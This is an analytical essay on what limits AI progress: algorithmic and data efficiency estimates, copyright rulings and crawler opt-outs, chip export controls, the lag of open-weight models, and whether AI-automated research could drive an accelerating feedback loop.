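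A 2024 study by Anson Ho and other researchers measured how well networks predict text, rather than how they score on benchmarks. It extended the Chinchilla formula so that each year of progress has the same effect as using a larger network and more text. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a reduction by a factor of about 2.7 each year.

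The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines how quickly other developers can match an existing capability. The institute sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on a benchmark index. For each score level, it identified the first model to reach that level and every later model that did so with less compute than any before it. A line through these points shows how fast the compute requirement fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, and an average with subjective weights was almost 60-fold.

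| Estimate | What has to stay the same | Gain per year | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | Accuracy of text prediction | 3 × | 27 × |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability score, measured at the frontier | 6 × | 216 × |
| MIRI, median | A benchmark score that some model has already reached | 16 × | 4,096 × |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 60 × | 216,000 × |

A developer who expects software to become six times as efficient each year, rather than three times, would plan to match today's best model in three years with an eighth of the compute needed at the slower rate.

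Catching up is faster partly because developers can train a model on the output of a better one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from Google's BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Developers at the frontier have no better model to learn from, so MIRI's figures are a poor guide to how fast the frontier advances.

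The estimates are also unstable. At individual score levels, the annual gain ranged from 2 times to 30,000 times. In the comments on MIRI's full post, a critic suspected that the result was largely due to two models with unusually high compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44 times, while the median stayed at 16. Other objections are harder to test. Newer models may have had more training aimed at benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute when they answer.

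Epoch AI's essay estimates the overall rate of software progress, including reinforcement learning, at about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

### How much of the gain comes from better data?

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of developers' gains came from better training text rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model design with its training method, and a public collection of text. They then trained small models with different combinations of old and new designs and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

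A model trained on the 2025 text needed one-twelfth as much compute as one trained on the 2019 text. Switching to the 2025 design and training method reduced compute by a factor of only 3.7. Changing the text, design and training method together reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Multiplying the two separate gains gives 44, about three times the measured gain, so estimates made this way can be far too high.

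Careful data selection may matter less for large models. A small network can store little, so it benefits a lot from well-chosen data. A large one can also learn from mediocre text, and strict filtering would leave it with too few tokens. Patel and Han also point out that many design changes keep very large training runs stable or let them fit into memory. A small experiment can't show the value of such changes.

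Results from DeepSeek's latest model, V4.1-Flash, suggest that data still matters at a larger scale. Before any reinforcement learning, the model roughly matched the company's larger V4-Pro with a quarter of the active parameters, which DeepSeek attributes partly to better training data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* states that the algorithms used after pre-training are unchanged and that all the important changes at those stages were in the data and tasks.

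Gains from data may be harder to sustain. Most of the collections Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web archive, and filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so much. Further gains would have to come from new sources, synthetic text or methods that learn more from scarce text.

### How much of the gain depends on growing compute?

An improvement is scale-dependent if it cuts the compute needed by a larger factor in a large training run than in a small one. Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, while a Transformer lets each token draw directly on earlier ones. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times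 as much to reach a higher one.

Most other changes the team tested saved less than a factor of two each, and the factor hardly changed with scale. The switch from the 2020 advice on model size to the Chinchilla rule was an exception, since the two recipes differ more as runs get larger. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the gains were:

| Change | Compute saved |
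|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 × |
| Older advice on model size to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 × |
| All scale-independent changes together | 2.6 × |
| Total | about 3,360 × |

In small runs, the team could account for a gain of less than 100 times, even with generous estimates for better data. The 2024 study had put the gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000 times. If the team is right, developers got most of that gain by training larger models with two good ideas, rather than by finding new ideas every year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the part that doesn't depend on scale at only about 9% a year, not counting better data and reinforcement learning.

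The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. The efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but shows no progress relative to ordinary Transformers because it is always twice theirs.

If the gains from better methods depend on scale, those methods can't fully replace more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case. Capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute, both in arbitrary units, but raising A above T has no effect. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 lifts capability from 20 to 100, but raising A further to 50 adds nothing until the developer gets more compute.

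The same paper offers a less gloomy explanation. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for other methods and find some.

The LSTM runs also used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, Epoch AI notes, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates over a further factor of 100,000 in compute. Better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Scale-dependent methods alone also can't explain why capabilities have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

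*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes frontier progress mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods available to all developers improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. Yet some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. A company with poor methods could therefore improve its models a lot without more chips by matching the methods of the best developers.

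Patel and Han compared methods at a fixed, small scale, so their experiment gives some idea of how much software progress would continue if compute stopped growing. Their yearly gain of 1.57 times compounds to 3.9 times over three years, compared with 27 times at the 2024 study's rate. Large developers could probably do better, because the experiment left out reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

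### What falling prices show

Prices offer a separate, indirect check. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a 2025 study, *Price of Progress*, which looked at open models to limit the effect of competition on prices. After accounting for falling hardware prices, the study estimated that efficiency improved about 3-fold a year. The cost of a given capability would then fall about 4.5-fold a year when combined with the 1.49-fold annual growth in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI reports.

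*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also reports that efficiency gains in running models are about as large as those in training them. This similarity proves little because, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues, the estimates measure different things, and the savings in running models come mostly from distillation.

Prices for closed models are weaker evidence of technical progress. Anthropic earned nearly $7 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing to serve customers, so it could have halved its prices without improving its technology.

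The price per token can also mislead a customer who wants to get a job done. If the customer can recognise a failed attempt and try again, the average cost is

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens, generates 5,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time. A completed task then costs 20 cents on average. A newer reasoning model costs $2 per million tokens but generates 100,000 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, so a completed task costs 25 cents. The price per token has fallen by 80%, but the task has become more expensive. On a harder task, where the older model succeeds 1% of the time and the newer one 50%, the cost falls from $5 to 40 cents.

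The computation an agent needs also depends on how often the model processes the same text. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final text has 100,000 tokens, but a system that reprocessed everything at each step would process 2.55 million. Storing the processed context avoids this, and a smaller record is cheaper to keep for users who come back later. DeepSeek needs about an eighth as much long-term storage for these records as it did with its previous model, and it keeps them for at least 72 hours.

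## Who can obtain the data and the chips?

Efficient software only helps a developer who has text to train on and chips to run it. Either can be plentiful worldwide but unavailable to a particular company. In November 2026, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, while developers in mainland China were short of computing power, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Similarly, a newspaper may let anyone read its website but forbid AI developers to collect the text.

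### How websites turn crawlers away

Developers gather web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and save copies. A site's owner can post a file called robots.txt that lists crawlers and the parts of the site each should avoid. An entry might ask GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, to avoid every page. The crawler's operator decides whether to comply. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) contrasts this voluntary system with blocking by network companies such as Cloudflare, which can reject a crawler's requests before they reach the site.

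In some countries robots.txt has legal force. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) notes that it is enforceable in Germany, with exceptions for scientific research, so a German university may be able to use pages that a company may not. EU law requires owners to state such refusals in machine-readable form, but there is no single way to do so. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, recommends thirteen techniques, according to its *AI preferences and opt-out signals*.

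The newest count comes from Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools. Its *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 12.7% of popular sites refuse AI crawlers by name, another 27.2% exclude all bots, and 1.8% explicitly allow AI crawlers. The 27.2% looks high, because *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that only 4% of the top million sites exclude Google's search crawler. Many of Zyte's sites may make an exception for search engines, or the two samples may differ.

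Outright refusals no longer seem to be spreading quickly. In late summer 2025, 10.6% of the top million sites fully blocked GPTBot. Zyte's 2026 figure, from a different sample, is 8.4%. TechnologyChecker (2026) used Cloudflare's data and found that explicit permissions had grown more than refusals over the year to September.

HasData, another vendor, found that 56.4% of news publishers refuse at least one AI crawler, compared with 10.3% of the most popular sites overall. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites do so, compared with 9.1% of sites that spread misinformation. A developer who respects every refusal therefore loses a larger share of reputable news sites than of misinformation sites. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a study that found a similar pattern in public training collections, where by April 2024 robots.txt restrictions covered just over 5% of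 all tokens but more than a quarter of those from the best-maintained sites.

According to *terms.txt*, more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes, so a site that blocks crawlers used for training can also disappear from search results.

Site owners' refusals have some effect. Cloudflare reports that GPTBot's reach fell from 35% to 29% of the sites Cloudflare protects in a year, as more customers blocked it. But according to PPC Land (2026), TollBit, a company that sells content licensing and bot monitoring, reported that roughly 15% of the AI agents fetching pages in Europe reached pages that the owners had closed to them. Those agents fetch pages to answer users' questions, so the figure is weak evidence about training crawlers.

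Refusing access also stops only later visits. A developer that saved a newspaper's archive in 2021 still has it, while a company founded in 2026 has to ask the newspaper for permission.

### What American courts have decided

In the United States, the "fair use" rule allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the work's market. They look especially at whether the use is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) lists the main decisions and concludes that no court has settled whether AI training is fair use in general.

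| Case | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not |
| Bartz settlement | Approved July 2026 | $1.5 billion for about 482,000 works |
| Kadrey v. Meta | June 2025 | Fair use, because the 13 authors had not shown harm to their market |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS | September 2026, on appeal | Training a competing legal search tool was not fair use |
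| Cases against OpenAI and Microsoft | Pending | OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to rule that training is fair use |

In Bartz, Judge William Alsup compared training to a person reading books, remembering their themes and style, and writing something new. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But he did not excuse the company for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries and keeping them for unspecified future use. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) points out that he never decided whether downloading pirated copies only for training would be fair use.

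The settlement pays about $3,000 per book before fees. According to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), it doesn't cover books missing from the agreed list, future conduct or anything Claude writes, so authors can still sue over those.

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days after the Bartz decision, but on the narrower ground that the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that Meta's models would flood the market for their books. He warned that such copying will often be illegal and that companies will generally need to pay. The authors are still pursuing a claim that Meta uploaded copyrighted works through the file-sharing system BitTorrent.

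To compete with the legal database Westlaw, the start-up ROSS trained a search tool on material made from Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law. The appeals court found that the tool served the same purpose as Westlaw and that ROSS could have used the court opinions, which are free. The court said that "ease is not a justification for copying" (quoted in National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*). The tool could only retrieve existing passages, and the court expressly distinguished it from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't decide the cases against chatbot developers.

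The ROSS ruling strengthens one argument for rights holders, because the court counted harm to a developing market for licences to train on headnotes. Judges Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count such harm. Chhabria objected that the reasoning is circular, since an owner could always have charged for a use, so counting lost licence fees would make every unlicensed use harmful. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the decisions. Evidence about licences may not matter if a court finds training transformative, but may decide the case otherwise.

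Rights holders can also argue that developers are able to pay for books, since Anthropic bought some of its books, and that a model trained on their work may then compete with them. Developers answer that training extracts patterns from a book and doesn't put copies of it on sale. Both arguments depend on facts that vary from case to case. For example, a model that writes passable romance novels threatens romance writers much more than historians.

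### What text costs

The price in the Bartz settlement shows how much the stakes differ between books and the whole web. Assuming 100,000 words per book, the 482,000 works contain about 69 billion tokens, so Anthropic is paying about 2 cents per token. At that price, the text for Beam's pre-training would cost over $500 billion. Buying one copy of each book at $20 would have cost less than $10 million, before scanning. A modest company can lawfully build a large library of books if other courts follow Alsup, but only the richest developers could afford one if courts require a licence for each work.

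Even a one-off penalty is harder for some companies to pay than for others. The $1.5 billion is about a sixth of what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, but more than ten times what MiniMax spent on computing for research in a year.

Licences can also shut out competitors. Some news sites have a licensing agreement with one AI developer and bar every well-known AI crawler except that developer's. The developer can keep collecting new articles that its rivals can't.

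Records of users' interactions with a product are even scarcer, because competitors can't crawl them. A coding assistant's records show the request, the model's attempt, the user's corrections and whether the user kept the result. Finished programs on the web leave out these intermediate steps. A million people who each exchange 10,000 tokens a day with a chatbot would produce 3.65 trillion tokens a year, about 15% of Beam's training text. Much of that would be repetitive or written by the model, and developers need permission to use it. There seems to be no public measurement of how much such records improve a model.

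### Who holds the chips

Fewer companies control advanced chips than control text. TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, and OpenAI alone had about 12% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The Colossus 2 data centre now has a tenth of the computing power that the whole world had in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined.

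Chinese companies also face a legal barrier. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports of the most powerful training chips and of chipmaking equipment, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues. The equipment controls make it harder for Chinese factories to replace the chips that China can't import.

In January 2026, the US government began to consider exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's newest, case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments could not exceed half the number sold in the United States, a third party had to test the chips in the US, and eligible chips faced a 25% tariff when they passed through the country. By May the US had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had delivered nothing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly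 allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The Chinese government wanted its companies to use Chinese chips and reportedly worried that the H200s might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

Several large Chinese internet companies eventually received about 10,000 H200s each. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could repeat Beam's pre-training in about ten days, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take four years. Each company's share was therefore enough to train a good model, but not to match the largest American runs.

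Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of approved chips from this generation in the quarter that ended in October, about 2% of its revenue. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain under the export ban.

Chinese developers have also rented advanced chips in foreign data centres, which a US rule of 16 November aims to prevent. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The newspaper also describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models which suggest that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. Official export figures therefore understate what Chinese developers have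 been able to use.

### Working with few chips

A university group faces no export ban but has far less money. Renting eight H100 chips for a month at $2 an hour each would cost about $11,500 and, at 40% utilisation, provide 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is enough for about 800 of Patel and Han's largest experiments. Pre-training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 130 times as much computation, and Grok 4 took about 60,000 times as much. At the same rental price, the 8.34 million chip-hours behind the whole Olmo 3 project would cost nearly $17 million. Small groups can therefore test ideas, but they mostly can't check whether those ideas still work at the scale of commercial models.

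They can also build on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and modify. This saves the cost of pre-training, but they must still pay to run the model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the recommended set-up for serving it has 64 or more chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In a Mozilla chart that the article cites, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 below. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in August 2025 that models on consumer graphics chips take a year or less to match the frontier.

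The shortage affects everyone else as customers. If a company's chips can generate 10 billion tokens in the busiest hour and its customers ask for 15 billion, it has to raise prices, make people wait, cap what each person may use or send some requests to a smaller model. Subscribers who pay a flat fee usually run into usage limits, while businesses that pay per token face higher prices. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that the head of the software company Kong said use of open models had surged because flagship models are "too expensive".

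Open-weight models can cost much less to use than closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared pairs of models on computer-security tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for Z.ai's open GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, so they include the closed developers' profit margins as well as their computing costs.

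### How far behind are open models?

Most leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies with much less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic. If access to chips alone determined how capable a model is, these models should be falling far behind.

Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind the best models from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. To judge this, it recalculated its capability index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model must have the higher score outright.

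The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro than Epoch AI's average lag. Its later report on GLM-5.2 compared that model to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

| What the testers compared | Lag |
|---|---|
| Best open models on Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, general capabilities (CAISI) | about 8 months |
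| GLM-5.2, general capabilities (CAISI) | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks (AISI) | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, cyber tasks (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's short tasks test separate skills, such as finding a flaw in a program. One of the longer tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have gained ground in this field. But in the long attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored below a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier even when it was new. AISI treats the long-attack results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Its simulated networks also have no active defenders.

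### Why followers may need less computing power

Some followers have caught up with remarkably little compute. These are Epoch AI's figures for four models, and it labels the compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative":

| Model | Release | Capability index | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
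| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 less than six months after it, with about an eleventh of the compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, they would account for a factor of only 2.3 over that time. The remaining factor of about five could come from copying, errors in the estimates, or training aimed at the benchmarks.

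*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines how AI companies that are behind might keep up with the leaders. They can invent better methods, but richer companies can afford more experiments and higher salaries. They can copy published or leaked methods, but the leaders can copy theirs too. They can also train on the output of a leading model, which helps followers more than leaders. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens that way, whereas about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of what DeepSeek's R1 model can do. *Keeping up with the GPTs* offers a guess that training on a leading model's output reduces the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold.

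Copying alone doesn't easily explain a four-month lag. If a new training run takes three months, as the essay supposes, a follower would have one month after a rival's release to work out what had changed and start its own run. Chinese developers have probably been doing much of the same research in parallel. They also spend more computing power on experiments than on final runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could just copy.

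### Why a short lag can overstate how close they are

A four-month lag means that open models are now where the frontier was four months ago. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this lag from the time open models will need to reach today's frontier, which may not be four months. The average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points. If open models improve at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, they will take about seven months to reach today's frontier, and the frontier will have moved again by then.

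Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models, too. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers train more heavily for the public ones. Its index also leaves out unreleased closed models. In July 2026, the British and American institutes found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models on computer-security tests (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

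Companies that train their models on the output of a leading company's model also depend on that company to sell it. If Anthropic or OpenAI offered its best model only to selected customers, competitors would have less output to train on and could fall further behind, even if their supply of chips stayed the same.

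## Can AI systems remove these limits by doing the research?

A developer who can't get more chips or text can look for methods that need less of both, and AI systems now do part of that research. This creates a feedback loop. An AI system finds a better training method, the developer uses it to train a more capable system on the same chips, and the new system finds the next improvement sooner. If the loop were strong enough, progress could speed up even if the supply of chips and data didn't grow.

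Many people call this recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) notes that they disagree about what the term means. Some apply it whenever models help build better models. Others require growth faster than exponential, or development without people. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes that each system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Progress could accelerate without meeting that standard. For example, if each improvement took twice as much work as the one before, but AI systems did three times as much work per month after each one, improvements would still arrive more and more quickly.

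When AI systems do AI research, they produce software but not chips. Testing a new method requires training models with it, which takes computing power no matter how many ideas there are.

### If experiments set the pace

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Researchers spend 30 of them thinking, writing code and studying results, and 70 waiting for experiments to run. Amdahl's law applies here too, because the experiments don't get any shorter. If AI systems did the 30 days of work instantly, the project would still take 70 days, so it would run only about 1.43 times as fast.

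The example assumes that researchers run the same experiments as before. With far more labour they might not need to. AI systems could read every earlier result before proposing a test, find a bug before it wastes a run, or stop a hopeless run on its first day. How much this helps depends on whether labour can replace compute, which economists often express with a formula like this one:

research progress = (0.3 × labourᵖ + 0.7 × computeᵖ)^(1/p)

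Labour and compute are multiples of today's amounts, and the weights come from the example. The exponent p, which can't be higher than 1, describes how easily labour replaces compute. At p = −1, the formula describes the project above, and no amount of labour can raise progress past 1.43 times. At zero or above, there is no ceiling. With compute fixed, the formula gives these speeds:

| How easily labour replaces compute | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
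|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (p = −1) | 1.37 × | 1.42 × | 1.43 × |
| Moderately (p close to 0) | 2.0 × | 4.0 × | 7.9 × |
| Easily (p = 0.5) | 2.7 × | 14 × | 104 × |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well labour replaces compute in AI research, using changes in their relative prices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they later wrote with Tom Cunningham of METR and six other economists, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. It suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. A cheaper way would be to ask research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

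Forethought makes a rough calculation similar to the middle row. It assumes that people and AI systems together do ten times as much thinking as people alone, and that thinking accounts for about half of research progress. Software progress would then be about three times as fast, and AI progress as a whole about twice as fast.

### What the companies report about themselves

Most of the evidence for a strong loop comes from AI companies, which measure their own work and choose which figures to publish. All the figures in this table come from Anthropic. The 26% is from a September post, and the rest are from *When AI builds itself*.

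| Anthropic's measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | low single digits, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 × | 8 ×, second quarter of 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Speed-up on a training-code task | about 3 ×, May 2025 | about 52 ×, April 2026 |
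| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

"Leads" is level 4 on a scale that Epoch AI developed and Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from 0, for work without AI, to 5, for work that AI does with no person involved. At level 4, the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction, and none of it was at level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rated the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that there is no standard method for such ratings and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI produced.

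In the training-code task, Claude must make a program that trains a small model run faster while still passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. But the rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up shows that newer models are much better at improving a program when they can use a test to check whether they have succeeded.

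METR tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible, whose contributors had already made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. According to The Decoder, six models started from one of the latest versions with budgets of up to $10,000 and made only small contributions. METR estimated that a further 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR considers this estimate very uncertain, but it implies that human experts would achieve a speed-up of about 4% for $10,000.

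*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. The robot can quickly pick the fruit within its reach, so how much it picks on the first day is a poor predictor of how much it will pick on the tenth. The two coding tests are consistent with this comparison, because the agents did far better on code that still had many easy improvements to make.

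Anthropic has also tested whether Claude agents can do research, by giving them an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model with a weaker one as its supervisor. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Their method also did not carry over well to full-sized models.

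Choosing a direction seems to be harder for the models. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had made a bad choice, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

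OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation put in 3.1 working days for every day of human work. The company says it now has an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still steer much of the work. Someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

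### More output than progress

An engineer who merges eight times as much code isn't necessarily making eight times as much progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what the eightfold figure implies if work other than coding is the bottleneck. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on such work, and each piece of code still needs as much of it as before. Even if coding became instant, they could produce only twice as much code. They could produce eight times as much only if the other work had taken no more than an eighth of their time. It seems more likely that they now write code they would once have skipped, such as the exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs that Anthropic mentions. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also reports that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, so review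 has become a bottleneck.

Faster experiments also bring less progress if people still have to choose which ones to run. Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals. Work with Claude has also produced far more new ideas than the company can pursue.

The most direct measure would be the speed of AI progress itself. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI, in a system card (a safety document that accompanies a new model). That finding may be out of date. Globaia, a website that covers AI trends among other subjects, reports that METR assessed Anthropic's research and estimated on 5 November that progress there had about doubled. METR's benchmark figure is higher than Anthropic's mainly because it includes newer,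 unreleased models. By this second-hand account, METR also said that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. Anthropic's spending on computing had also risen 3.8-fold in a year, so AI-led research may not account for all of any increase in speed.

### How strong does the feedback have to be?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that this would unquestionably lead to an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues show that such an explosion isn't certain. Even if AI systems did all the research, each improvement might be so much harder to find than the last that progress would slow down.

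An acceleration is self-sustaining if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without more human researchers, training compute or other outside inputs. Whether they can depends on a feedback number, F. When training methods become 1% more efficient, researchers and AI systems find further improvements F% faster. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1 − F) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months and F is 0.8, the next two take 13.8 and 15.8 months. If F is 1.2, they take 10.4 and 9.1 months. Progress therefore accelerates only if F is above 1.

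In most industries F is well below 1, which is why companies have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of growth. AI research has an additional source of feedback, because its product can help with the work. To estimate whether this is enough, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

return to research × extra research effort per capability point × capability points from better methods > 1

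The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The calculation assumes that both triple each year, so the return is 1. The last factor is about 6.5, because a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute grows 2.7-fold. This assumes that better methods have the same effect as more compute. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher would have to increase research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 increased its research effort by more than that.

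The actual figure is probably lower. In a survey of 130 research employees in March 2026, the median answer was that Claude made people four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when most evidence showed a benefit close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

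Even the 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would be only 4% per point. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Labour is also only one part of research, so making people more productive raises total research effort by less.

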